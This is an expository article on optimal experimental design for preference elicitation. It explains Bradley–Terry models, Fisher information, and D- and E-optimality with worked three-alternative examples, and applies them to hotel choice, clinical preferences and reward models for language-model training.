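# Optimality criteria for choosing which preferences to ask about

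## How preferences are modelled and what a question teaches

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person or group wants by asking questions. A travel site uses it to learn which hotels a visitor would like, and a hiring panel can use it to narrow a long list of candidates. Chatbot developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train on the replies. There are usually far more possible questions than anyone will answer, so the system needs a rule for choosing the next one. Statisticians have studied such rules since at least the 1940s under the name of optimal design. Each rule is based on an optimality criterion, a single number that measures how good or bad the remaining uncertainty is.

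Scoring a question requires a model that links preferences to answers and a measure of how much one answer narrows that model down.

### Alternatives, attributes and utilities

An *alternative* is one of the options, and its *attributes* are the numbers that describe it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, described New York hotels to crowdworkers by four attributes: average guest rating, price per night, time to Times Square and time to the nearest airport. A preference model uses the attributes to give each alternative a *utility*, a number that is higher for more preferred alternatives. In the simplest model, the utility is a weighted sum of the attributes, where each point of guest rating adds a fixed amount and each dollar of price subtracts another fixed amount. These weights are the unknown parameters.

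The weights can also vary with the person. In *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013) use the example of sushi, where a buyer's salary may affect how much the price matters but hardly affect how much the heaviness of the dish matters. Their model also gives every alternative an intrinsic utility that is the same for everyone. If there are no attributes, only this intrinsic utility remains, and each alternative has its own parameter.

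A reward model, which scores an AI system's outputs during training, has the same structure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the reward as a weighted sum of attributes, which are the numbers in the language model's internal representation of a prompt and an answer (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B). In practice, developers usually train the whole network along with the weights, so the weighted sum is a useful simplification.

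### From utilities to answers

People are not perfectly consistent, and somebody who finds two hotels about equally attractive may choose one today and the other tomorrow. The model therefore predicts probabilities. Write u(A) for the utility of alternative A, and call the difference u(A) − u(B) the *margin* between A and B. The Bradley–Terry model sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

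A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 5 gives more than 99%. The margin equals the logarithm of the odds. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ernst Zermelo first worked out the model for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of picks: the respondent takes a favourite from the full set, then a favourite from what is left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(utility). For three alternatives,

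P(A, then B, then C) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) + exp(u(C))] × exp(u(B)) / [exp(u(B)) + exp(u(C))].

With two alternatives there is only one pick, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The series of picks can also stop early, which is how Zhao and colleagues handle questions such as "rank your top four of these ten hotels".

Both are random utility models. They assume that when a respondent answers, a random error is added to each alternative's utility, and the respondent orders the alternatives by the resulting totals. Errors from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) produce exactly these formulas. Louis Thurstone had assumed normal errors instead, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two assumptions usually lead to very similar fits.

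The assumption that one number per alternative is enough matters more. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that no set of utilities can reproduce a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. With n alternatives there are n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, which Bradley–Terry describes with n−1 free parameters. Having so few parameters lets the model learn from few answers, but it also means the model can be wrong in ways that no choice of questions will fix.

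Only n−1 of the n utilities are free because answers depend only on the differences between utilities. Adding 10 to every utility leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so no number of questions can determine the absolute level. By convention, analysts either make the utilities sum to zero or set one alternative's utility to zero and measure the others from there. Liu and colleagues make the same point about reward models, whose scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

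### The information in one comparison

What a comparison can teach depends on its *difference vector*, the attributes of the first alternative minus those of the second. Call this vector x and the vector of unknown weights θ. The margin is then xᵀθ, the attribute differences multiplied by their weights and summed. Let y be 1 if the respondent prefers the first alternative and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that the model gives to y = 1. In the form used by Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, the log-likelihood of one answer, which measures how well a given θ accounts for it, is

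y · xᵀθ − log(1 + exp(xᵀθ)).

Differentiate once with respect to θ and the result is (y − p)x. This is the surprise in the answer times the difference vector. Differentiate again and the result is −p(1−p)xxᵀ, where xxᵀ is the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th attribute differences. The Fisher information is this second derivative with its sign reversed:

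information from one comparison = p(1−p) xxᵀ.

The information measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. When the curvature is strong, the fit gets worse quickly as θ moves away from the best value, so the answer rules out more values of θ. At given weights, the information does not depend on the respondent's answer y, so a system can calculate it before asking.

The first factor, p(1−p), is the variance of the answer. It peaks at 0.25 when both outcomes are equally likely, and falls to 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time and about 0.01 when it wins 99% of the time. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare the lopsided case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which a spectator learns almost nothing about either player's strength.

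The second factor, xxᵀ, determines which weights the answer gives information about. If two hotels have the same price, the price entry of x is zero, and choosing between them gives no direct information about the weight on price. Doubling every attribute difference quadruples this factor. When an alternative is compared with itself, both answers are equally likely, so p(1−p) is at its maximum, but the information is zero because x is zero.

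The second factor, the length of the difference vector, is easy to overlook. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, reduces the subject to measuring where uncertainty is highest, which for a single answer means p near one half. This is right when all the difference vectors have the same length, as in the one-dimensional testing model with which the course begins. When the lengths vary, increasing one factor tends to reduce the other, because a bigger difference in attributes tends to bring a bigger margin and a more predictable answer. Suppose that price is the only attribute and the system can choose any price gap. The information about the price weight then peaks at a margin of about 2.4, where the cheaper hotel is chosen 92% of the time. Shen and colleagues similarly say that good comparisons should cover a wide range of attribute differences while keeping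 the differences in reward moderate.

Each pick in a Plackett–Luce ranking contributes information equal to the covariance matrix of the attributes among the alternatives still available, weighted by their chances of being picked next. For two alternatives, that matrix is again p(1−p)xxᵀ. A long ranking therefore provides information from several picks in one question, but it takes more of the respondent's time.

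### From information to the variance of a margin

The information from all the answers so far adds up to the *information matrix*, whose inverse approximates the covariance matrix of the weights θ. With enough data, the uncertainty about θ is roughly a normal distribution with that covariance, centred on the current estimate. A Bayesian treatment adds the precision of the prior (the inverse of its covariance) to the information matrix before inverting. The prior also helps early on, when an alternative that has won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite estimated utility.

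If Σ is the covariance matrix, the variance of the margin between two alternatives with difference vector x is xᵀΣx. In the case where each alternative has its own parameter, this is the familiar rule for a difference:

Var(u(A) − u(B)) = Var(u(A)) + Var(u(B)) − 2 Cov(u(A), u(B)).

The covariance matters because errors in two utilities often have the same sign and then cancel in the margin. (Azari Soufiani and colleagues print this term with a plus sign, which looks like a slip.) We can calculate the variance of a margin even if nobody has compared A with B directly, provided that the answers so far, or the prior, connect the two alternatives somehow.

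The normal approximation is less certain when a system chooses each question based on earlier answers, because the standard proofs assume that answers are independent given the list of questions. Han and colleagues, for instance, prove that estimated margins are approximately normal in large, well-connected sets of comparisons, but only when the schedule of comparisons and the pairs of interest are fixed beforehand. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) addresses the adaptive case in school assessment, where teachers judge pairs of essays. Its convergence result relies on the system sometimes picking a pair at random instead of the one with the best score. Most work on elicitation uses the approximation without this safeguard, which is probably harmless for ranking questions by usefulness but less so for interpreting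 the resulting probabilities literally.

### The elicitation loop

With these pieces in place, adaptive elicitation is a loop. Azari Soufiani and colleagues set it out in a form that later work has largely kept:

1. Estimate the parameters from the answers collected so far. A small batch of randomly chosen questions gets the process started.
2. Compute the information matrix at that estimate.
3. For every question on the list, work out what the matrix would become after an answer, and score the result with the chosen criterion.
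4. Ask the question with the best score, add the answer to the data, and return to the first step.

A *design* is the resulting choice of questions, or the share of the budget that each question receives. In the 2013 version, the system chose whom to ask, and that person ranked all the alternatives. Zhao and colleagues let the system choose the person and the type of question together, and divided the expected gain by the cost of the answer.

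The third step scores a question before its answer is known. Strictly, the score should be an average over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. Azari Soufiani and colleagues instead evaluate the criterion at the current estimate. This is fairly natural for pairwise comparisons, because the answer y does not appear in the information formula. But the answer will also change the estimated utilities, and this approximation ignores that change. The omission matters more for a criterion that uses the estimated margins, such as minimum pairwise certainty, than for one that uses only the matrix.

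The loop is used in quite different fields. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies the loop to clinicians, who compare treatment outcomes one pair at a time. The aim is to estimate the effect of a treatment, so uncertainty about the clinicians' preferences matters only to the extent that it affects that estimate. Because their aims differ, the two systems could ask different questions even if they had the same data.

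### Three alternatives, one question

A small example is enough to show how the criteria can lead to different choices of question. Three alternatives, A, B and C, each have their own parameter. The current estimates are 2.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, where C is fixed at zero and there is no prior. Each pair has an information weight from earlier questions, equal to the sum of p(1−p) over all comparisons of that pair. The weights are 1 for A–B, 1 for A–C and 9 for B–C, which correspond to roughly 12, 14 and 36 comparisons at the current estimates.

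With C pinned, the unknowns are u(A) and u(B). The difference vectors are (1, −1) for A–B, (1, 0) for A–C and (0, 1) for B–C. Multiplying each xxᵀ by its weight and adding up gives an information matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 10). Its determinant is 2 × 10 − 1 = 19, so the inverse has rows (10/19, 1/19) and (1/19, 2/19). The margin variances follow directly:

- A–C: 10/19 = 0.526
- B–C: 2/19 = 0.105
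- A–B: 10/19 + 2/19 − 2 × 1/19 = 10/19 = 0.526

Electrical resistance gives the same numbers without matrices. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, linked it to the error in such estimates, and Han and colleagues apply the same analogy to individual margins. Each alternative is a junction, and each pair is a wire whose conductance is its information weight. The variance of a margin is the resistance between the two junctions. B and C are connected by a direct wire of conductance 9 and a detour through A, whose two wires of conductance 1 in series have a combined conductance of 1/2. The variance is therefore 1/(9 + 1/2) = 0.105. A and B are connected by a direct wire of conductance 1 and a detour through C of conductance 1 × 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9, so the variance is 1/(1 + 0.9) = 0.526. The variance between A and C is the same.

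The circuit also shows that an answer about one pair gives information about the others. One more comparison of A with B would lower the A–B variance from 0.526 to about 0.504. It would lower the A–C variance almost as much, to about 0.509, because B and C are strongly linked.

One more comparison adds p(1−p) to a pair's weight, with p calculated from the estimated margin. For A–B the margin is 2.3, so p = 0.909 and one more comparison adds 0.909 × 0.091 = 0.083. The same calculation applies to the other two pairs.

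| Pair | Estimated margin | Weight so far | Margin variance | Standard deviation | Chance that the first wins | Weight added by one more comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2.3 | 1 | 0.526 | 0.73 | 91% | 0.083 |
| A–C | 2.5 | 1 | 0.526 | 0.73 | 92% | 0.070 |
| B–C | 0.2 | 9 | 0.105 | 0.32 | 55% | 0.248 |

Suppose the budget allows one more question. Comparing B with C would add about three times as much weight as either of the other questions, but to the margin that earlier answers have already measured best. The margins involving A have five times the variance, but A's lead is more than three standard deviations and hardly in doubt. The order of B and C could easily be the reverse of the estimate, and if they are almost equal, it may take a great many questions to determine their order.

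## D-optimality and total uncertainty about the model

Each possible question in the example would improve some margins more than others, so a system with one question left needs a single score to choose between them. D-optimality scores the whole information matrix by its determinant (hence the D). The D-optimal design is the one within budget with the largest determinant of the information matrix, or equivalently the smallest determinant of the covariance matrix. According to the survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024), the practice of labelling criteria with letters dates to the statistician Jack Kiefer in 1958.

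The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, which came to 19 in the example. In terms of the information weights w of the three pairs, it is

w(AB) × w(AC) + w(AB) × w(BC) + w(AC) × w(BC) = 1 + 9 + 9 = 19.

Each product corresponds to one way of connecting all three alternatives using only two pairs. If nobody has compared A with either of the others, w(AB) and w(AC) are both zero, so the determinant is zero too, however often people have compared B with C.

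Bayesian D-optimality removes this zero by adding the precision of the prior to the information matrix and maximising the determinant of the sum. Chaloner and Verdinelli (1995), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, note that data from an earlier experiment enter the formula in the same way. An adaptive system can therefore treat everything it has learned so far as the prior for its next question.

### What the determinant measures

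At a given level of confidence, say 95%, the plausible values of the parameters fill an ellipsoid around the current estimate, or an ellipse if there are two parameters. Its volume is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the determinant, so a D-optimal design makes it as small as possible. The level of confidence doesn't affect which design is chosen, because going from 95% to 99% enlarges every design's ellipsoid by the same factor. In the example, the 95% ellipse for u(A) and u(B) has an area of about 4.3.

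Each eigenvalue of the information matrix is the amount of information along one axis of the ellipsoid, and the length of that axis is inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. In the example, the eigenvalues are 10.12 and 1.88. The direction with the smaller eigenvalue is almost entirely the utility of A, because few answers have given much information about it.

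The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so raising either one by 10% raises the determinant by 10%. The same absolute gain in information helps more where there is less to start with, since an extra 0.1 is a 5% gain on the smaller eigenvalue and a 1% gain on the larger. D-optimality therefore favours directions with little information, without concentrating on the worst one. *Multiparameter Maximum Information States for Coherent Diffraction Measurements* (2026), a paper on optics, places D-optimality in a family of criteria that maximise averages of the eigenvalues. D-optimality maximises their geometric mean, A-optimality their harmonic mean, and E-optimality the smallest eigenvalue.

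Entropy gives a third reading of the same number. The entropy of a probability distribution measures how uncertain we are about the quantity it describes, and for a normal distribution with k parameters and information matrix M it equals

(k/2) log(2πe) − ½ log det(M).

The first term does not depend on which question the system asks, so the question that maximizes the determinant also minimizes the entropy, as long as the normal approximation holds.

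### The gain from one question

A comparison with difference vector x adds p(1−p)xxᵀ to the information matrix M. There is no need to compute a new determinant for every candidate question, because a standard identity, the matrix determinant lemma, gives

det(M + p(1−p)xxᵀ) = det(M) × [1 + p(1−p) xᵀM⁻¹x].

This follows from factoring out M, which leaves the matrix I + p(1−p)M⁻¹xxᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This matrix leaves any vector at right angles to x unchanged and stretches M⁻¹x by the factor in square brackets. Its eigenvalues are therefore all 1 except one, which equals that factor.

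The expression xᵀM⁻¹x is the current variance of the margin, so the rule is short:

growth of the determinant = 1 + (information weight of the answer) × (current variance of the margin).

A question scores well when its answer is hard to predict and the system does not yet know the margin precisely. For the three pairs in the example, the factors are

- A–B: 1 + 0.083 × 0.526 = 1.044
- A–C: 1 + 0.070 × 0.526 = 1.037
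- B–C: 1 + 0.248 × 0.105 = 1.026

A D-optimal system asks people to compare A with B, which raises the determinant from 19 to about 19.8 and shrinks the area of the confidence ellipse by 2.1%. The answer to B–C would carry more weight, but the variance of its margin is low enough to make it a worse choice than A–B. A–B beats A–C only because A's lead over B is slightly smaller, which makes the answer a little harder to predict.

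### Expected information gain

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by their expected information gain, which is the reduction in entropy averaged over the possible results. Chaloner and Verdinelli show that, for a linear model with normal errors, maximising this gain is the same as Bayesian D-optimality. Preference models are not linear in this sense, since the answer is a choice whose variance depends on the margin, so the two criteria agree only approximately.

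Pfeiffer, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive Polling for Information Aggregation*, applied the idea to pairwise comparisons by crowdworkers, who judged which of two pictures contained more dots. For every pair, their method refits the model twice, once for each possible answer. It then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each refitted distribution from the current one and averages the two values, weighted by the probability of each answer. The next worker gets the pair with the largest average.

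The divergence between two normal distributions has three terms: one for the change in the variances, one for the shift in the estimates, and the logarithm of the ratio of the determinants. In a linear normal model, the first two cancel on average, leaving only the determinants. Azari Soufiani and colleagues therefore classify the method as D-optimality. With refitted preference models, the cancellation is only approximate. Refitting the model for each of the two possible answers also accounts for how an answer would move the estimated utilities. This takes more computing time, since 12 pictures form 66 pairs and each question therefore needs 132 refits.

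Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, found a way to avoid the refits. The expected fall in entropy about the parameters equals the mutual information between the parameters and the answer, and mutual information is symmetric. It can be worked out from the side of the answer, which has only two possible values:

expected information gain = uncertainty of the answer − average uncertainty of the answer if we knew the utilities.

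The term after the minus sign measures the respondent's inconsistency, which learning cannremove. Houlsby and colleagues call the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because it selects questions on which the plausible parameter values give confident but conflicting predictions.

The table applies both calculations to the example, using the current normal distribution of each margin.

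| Pair | Growth of determinant | Gain implied by the determinant (bits) | Uncertainty of the answer (bits) | Uncertainty left if we knew the utilities (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1.044 | 0.031 | 0.496 | 0.462 | 0.034 |
| A–C | 1.037 | 0.026 | 0.442 | 0.412 | 0.029 |
| B–C | 1.026 | 0.019 | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.018 |

The determinant and the expected information gain rank the questions in the same order and give similar values. Rounding explains the small mismatch in the A–C row. When the variance of a margin is small, both are about half of p(1−p) times that variance, in nats.

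A rule that picks the question with the least predictable answer would choose B–C, where the answer has almost a full bit of uncertainty, nearly all of it noise. Houlsby and colleagues mention that such rules sometimes repeatedly choose cases near the boundary between two answers, and they included the subtraction in their score to prevent this.

### Why units make no difference

Suppose a hotel site records prices in cents instead of dollars. Every price difference becomes 100 times larger and the weight on price 100 times smaller, so the margins and the predicted answers stay the same. The determinant of the information matrix grows by a factor of 10,000 for every candidate question, so the ranking of the questions does not change. This is also clear from the formula for a single question, which contains only the predictability of the answer and the variance of the margin, neither of which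 depends on the units.

The same holds for any invertible linear change of parameters. A designer could replace "time to Times Square" and "time to the airport" with their sum and their difference and still get the same questions. Fixing a different alternative's utility at zero also leaves the questions unchanged. *Optimal experimental design* notes that other criteria generally lack this invariance. A-optimality, for instance, adds up the variances of the individual weights, so measuring price in cents instead of dollars changes how much the price weight contributes to the sum.

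D-optimality does not depend on the scale of the attributes, which is a practical advantage for reward models. A reward model's attributes are numbers inside a neural network and have no natural units, so a criterion that depended on their scale would give different questions under different arbitrary scalings.

### Adaptations to preference data

Textbook D-optimality assumes that the system chooses one measurement at a time from instruments of equal quality. Preference data for language models come in other forms, so researchers have adapted the method.

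*Ranked lists.* An annotator may have to rank several answers to the same prompt. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole list as the unit of choice. A list's information matrix is the sum of xxᵀ over the difference vectors x of all pairs of answers in it, so a list of five answers contributes ten terms. The paper's algorithm, Dope, finds the share of the budget for each list that maximises the determinant of the weighted sum of these matrices, then draws lists at random according to those shares.

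This calculation happens before anyone has answered a question. The objective has no false peaks, so standard software can solve it. With d attributes, there is always an optimal solution that uses at most d(d+1)/2 lists. One of the experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues has 36 attributes and 2,000 prompts, so at most 666 prompts need a share of the budget. They also extend a classical theorem by Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz from single measurements to lists. The extended theorem shows that the same shares minimise the largest prediction variance of any list, a goal known as G-optimality.

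*Questions and annotators together.* Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the system choose who answers as well as what to ask. They describe each annotator by a consistency parameter β (they call it rationality), which can differ between subjects such as law and mathematics. The probability of an answer depends on β times the margin, so a high β means that the annotator nearly always picks the alternative with the higher utility. The growth factor for a question becomes

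1 + β² p(1−p) × (current variance of the margin),

with p calculated for that annotator. At each step the system computes this score for every combination of question and annotator and picks the highest.

They prove that the most consistent annotator is not always the most informative. By the formula, an annotator with β = 2 provides more than three times as much information as one with β = 1 when the margin is 0.5, but only about a fifth as much when the margin is 3, because the first annotator's answer is then almost certain in advance. A less consistent annotator will sometimes choose the worse alternative, and how often that happens reveals the size of the margin.

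Liu and colleagues conclude that legal questions, for example, should not go only to lawyers, which goes further than the theorem does. The model assumes that a non-expert's errors are random and become rarer as the margin grows, but a real non-expert may have a systematic preference, perhaps for longer or more confident answers, which would bias the model's estimates of the utilities. The theory also assumes each β is known, but in practice the system has to estimate it from earlier answers.

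The paper fills a gap in the theory of adaptive questioning by proving that, as the number of answers grows, the weights estimated by this procedure become approximately normal with the covariance of the D-optimal design. The proof assumes that the attributes are bounded, that the optimal design gives information about every weight, and that the utilities are a weighted sum.

A neural reward model has too many parameters for a determinant over all of them to be practical, so Shen and colleagues use only the final layer. They treat the layer's inputs as the attributes and its weights as the unknown parameters, which makes the problem linear again. They use the current reward model to estimate p for each candidate pair. After each batch of answers, they retrain the entire network, so the attributes also change from round to round.

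Their basic version maximises the determinant for the new batch alone, so the batch is varied but may repeat what earlier batches covered. Their second version, which they call past-aware, adds the information from all previous answers before taking the determinant. This is Bayesian D-optimality in the sense of Chaloner and Verdinelli. In a small two-dimensional illustration, the D-optimal batches were varied and contained many anchor points, each often compared with several other points. Both versions did well in the experiments on language models.

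The approach depends on what the network has learned. If the final layer does not represent a quality people care about, such as whether a citation is real, the determinant has no term for it and the system will not choose questions to learn about it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs informative embeddings, the numerical representations of text that their reward model starts from.

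### Designs with and without p(1−p)

The factor p(1−p) depends on the weights that the system is trying to learn. One way around this is to assume that both options in every pair are equally likely to be chosen, as Großmann, Graßhoff and Schwabe do in *A catalogue of designs for partial profiles in paired comparison experiments*. They work in a tradition of printed questionnaires for consumer research, where the designer must settle all the questions in advance. Under their assumption, the factor is ¼ everywhere and cancels out, leaving a linear problem whose solutions they tabulate for 49 cases. Taken literally, the assumption means that nobody has any preferences among the attributes. It is a reasonable starting point before any data come in, but it becomes less accurate with every strong preference that the answers reveal.

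Mukherjee and colleagues derive a similar design differently, by replacing the terms that depend on the weights with a lower bound. This gives a valid guarantee but treats lopsided and balanced comparisons alike. Liu and colleagues object that such a design may not be optimal for the Bradley–Terry model, and they use the current estimate of p instead, as do Shen and colleagues.

In the example, suppose the estimated utilities are correct and a designer can divide a large new budget among the three pairs. Without the factor p(1−p), the D-optimal design gives each pair a third of the questions. With it, the shares are 39% for A–B, 14% for A–C and 47% for B–C. A–B is still the best next question in both versions, because it has received only about 19% of the questions so far.

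Ignoring the factor p(1−p) does more harm when the margins vary more widely. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the attribute vectors and the weight vector all have length at most 1, so no margin can exceed 2 and p(1−p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25. The factor can then change the information in a comparison by at most 2.4 times, which may help explain why they saw no benefit from a more adaptive design when annotators compared two answers at a time. With margins of up to 5, the range would be almost 40-fold, and a design that ignored the factor would include many questions whose answers were nearly certain in advance.

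Estimating p has its own risk. *Optimal experimental design* calls evaluating the criterion at a single best guess relatively crude, since the result may depend heavily on that guess. If unusual early answers put a margin at 4 when it is really 1, the system will underestimate the information in that comparison by a factor of 11. It may then avoid the question that would correct the mistake. Averaging the criterion over a range of plausible weights reduces this risk but takes more computation. A fixed design avoids the risk and lets hundreds of annotators work at the same time. It therefore makes sense to start with a design that ignores p(1−p), and to use the estimates once there are enough answers to trust them roughly.

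### Effort on parameters that no decision needs

In the example, D-optimality chooses A–B as the next question, although only the order of B and C is in real doubt. If the estimates stayed as they are, the system would ask 17 questions in a row about A and B before B–C became the better choice. Those answers would measure A's lead more precisely, which helps someone who wants to know how much better A is, for example to decide whether it is worth a higher price. They are almost useless to someone who only wants to pick the best alternative, and someone who wants a complete ranking needs to know the order of B and C.

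With attributes, the waste can be harder to see. Suppose all the hotels a traveller could book are equally far from the airport. The weight on airport distance cannot affect the choice between them, but if the possible questions include hotels elsewhere, a D-optimal system will use some of its questions to learn that weight. Halving the variance of an irrelevant weight raises the determinant as much as halving the variance of a decisive one, if the rest of the matrix stays the same. This follows from the criterion's invariance to units, which also means that multiplying an attribute by 100 to mark it as important does not change the questions.

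A designer who can specify which combinations of the parameters matter, such as a few margins, can use D_A-optimality, which minimises the determinant of the covariance matrix of those combinations. If the only selected margin is B–C, one more comparison of B with C lowers its variance from 0.1053 to 0.1026, while a comparison of A with B lowers it only to 0.1050, so the system would now ask about B and C. Houlsby and colleagues make a similar change to the expected information gain, separating the parameters of interest from other unknown parameters. *Optimal experimental design* warns that the best questions for a chosen quantity can differ drastically from the best questions for the parameters as a whole.

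Often, though, nobody knows in advance which quantities will matter. Houlsby and colleagues justify information-based criteria by arguing that the eventual task may be unknown, or that the same model may have to serve several tasks. Reward models fit this description fairly well, because they have to score answers that no language model has yet written. Liu and colleagues also argue that poor information in any direction could lead to a wrong ranking of answers. That can happen only if some future pair of answers differs in that direction and the margin between them is small enough for the error to reverse their ranking.

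The case for D-optimality is weaker when the goal is a ranking. Azari Soufiani and colleagues caution that criteria that maximize certainty about the parameters may not work well for ranking the alternatives. Mukherjee and colleagues say the same of their own designs. Their bound on the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs falls exponentially with the number of questions times the square of each margin, so the smallest margins dominate it. But Dope fixes its questions without estimating the margins, and D-optimality with estimated p uses margin estimates only to predict how informative an answer will be.

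## E-optimality and the largest remaining uncertainty

E-optimality scores a design by the smallest eigenvalue of its information matrix, and the E-optimal design is the one within budget for which that eigenvalue is largest. A large gain in one direction therefore can't make up for slow progress in another, as it can under D-optimality, which multiplies the eigenvalues. Zhao and colleagues credit the criterion to a 1955 paper by Ehrenfeld. Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, explain that the E stands for "extreme".

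### The worst-known combination of parameters

The estimate of a weighted combination of the parameters, with coefficients q, has variance qᵀM⁻¹q, where M is the information matrix. Doubling every coefficient quadruples this variance, so combinations must be compared at a fixed length, and by convention the squared coefficients sum to 1. The largest variance among these unit-length combinations is 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of M. An E-optimal design maximizes that eigenvalue, which makes the least precisely estimated combination as precise as the budget allows. This minimizes the length of the confidence ellipsoid's longest axis, whereas D-optimality minimizes the ellipsoid's volume.

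When each alternative has its own parameter, the calculation has to leave out the direction that raises every utility by the same amount. In the running example, the information matrix for A, B and C has rows (2, −1, −1), (−1, 10, −9) and (−1, −9, 10). Every row sums to zero, so this common shift has an eigenvalue of zero, and no comparison can change that. The other eigenvalues are 3, for the direction (2, −1, −1), which sets A against B and C together, and 19, for the direction (0, 1, −1), which sets B against C.

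Fixing one alternative's utility at zero also removes the shift, but then the smallest eigenvalue depends on which alternative the analyst picks. It is 1.88 with B or C fixed and 1 with A fixed. The choice of question can change too. With C fixed, one more A–C comparison raises the smallest eigenvalue to 1.946 and one more A–B comparison raises it to 1.939, but A–B is better when the utilities sum to zero. The zero-sum version treats the alternatives equally, so it is the natural choice unless one alternative is a reference, such as a placebo or the current version of a product. *E- and R-optimality of block designs for treatment-control comparisons* (2018) studies that case and proves that the E-optimal design also gives the most precise comparison between the control and the average of the other treatments.

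A prior can hide the same problem. If every utility has an independent prior with precision 0.1, the three eigenvalues become 0.1, 3.1 and 19.1. The smallest now corresponds to the common shift and stays at 0.1 whatever the system asks, so E-optimality gives every question the same score. D-optimality avoids this because the shift's eigenvalue multiplies every determinant by the same constant.

### What one more question adds

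In the example, one more comparison of A with B raises the smallest eigenvalue from 3 to 3.124, and one more comparison of A with C raises it to 3.105. One more comparison of B with C leaves it at exactly 3, because B and C have the same coefficient in the weak direction, so comparing them gives no information about that direction.

A–B was also the best choice under D-optimality, but B–C had some value. The criteria differ more in how long a system would keep asking about A. If the estimates stayed as they are, a D-optimal system would turn to B–C after 17 questions. An E-optimal system would first ask roughly 200 questions about A, until all three pairs had an information weight of about 9.

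When the weights are all 9, both eigenvalues equal 27, and a single question can raise only one of them. The smallest eigenvalue stays at 27 whichever pair the system chooses, so a rule that evaluates only the next question scores every pair equally. The system needs a way to break ties, or it has to evaluate questions in batches.

Stanford's course uses p(1−p) times the current variance of the margin as an "E-optimal proxy". This quantity also determines how much the determinant grows, so maximising it always selects the D-optimal question. In the example, B–C scores 0.026 even though that question adds nothing to the smallest eigenvalue.

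### From the eigenvalue to individual margins

The difference vector of a pair such as A–B is (1, −1, 0), whose squared length is 2. Its variance is therefore at most twice that of the worst unit-length combination:

variance of any margin ≤ 2 / (smallest eigenvalue).

In the example, the bound is 2/3 = 0.667, while the largest actual variance is 0.526. The variance is below the bound because only three quarters of the A–B difference vector's squared length lies along the weak direction. The other quarter lies along the strong direction, so the variance is 1.5/3 + 0.5/19 = 0.526. The bound would be exact only if the weak direction were a difference between two alternatives.

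With many alternatives, the bound can be much looser. Suppose 100 hotels are split evenly between two cities, with very strong links within each city and a total information weight of only 1 between the cities. The variance of a margin between hotels in different cities is about 1, but the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.04, so the bound is 50. If instead 99 hotels have strong links to one another and a total weight of 1 connects the last hotel to the rest, the largest margin variance is again about 1, but the smallest eigenvalue is about 1.01, roughly 25 times as large.

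E-optimality thus rates the two-city survey as far worse, although the worst margin is equally uncertain in both surveys, because 2,500 margins are affected in the two-city survey and 99 in the other. Someone who wants to rank all 100 hotels may well agree with this rating. A guarantee about the single worst margin requires a criterion that measures that margin directly.

### The connectivity of the comparison graph

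The comparisons form a graph in which each alternative is a point and each compared pair is joined by a link, weighted by how much information their comparisons provide. The information matrix is the Laplacian of this graph, and its smallest eigenvalue after the zero for the common shift is the graph's *algebraic connectivity*. Osting, Brune and Osher (2012), in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, use this identity to turn the choice of comparisons into the problem of building a well-connected graph.

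If the graph falls into two separate pieces, the algebraic connectivity is zero and the data cannot determine how the pieces compare. If only a few links hold two groups together, the value is low. For any split of n alternatives into two groups,

smallest eigenvalue ≤ n × (total weight of the links between the groups) / (number of pairs between the groups).

Separating A from B and C in the example gives 3 × 2/2 = 3, so the bound is exact here. The bound is also a quick way to find a weakness in a large survey, since checking a suspicious split takes only a sum and a division.

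Finding the best set of whole comparisons to add is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently), so Osting and colleagues use a greedy method. They compute the weak direction F, which has one coefficient for each alternative, and add the pair with the largest (F_i − F_j)². Their comparisons are numerical differences with equal error variance, so they can choose every comparison before seeing any results. For yes-or-no answers, the corresponding score is p(1−p)(F_i − F_j)². In the example, this gives 0.124 for A–B, 0.105 for A–C and zero for B–C, which matches the gains calculated above.

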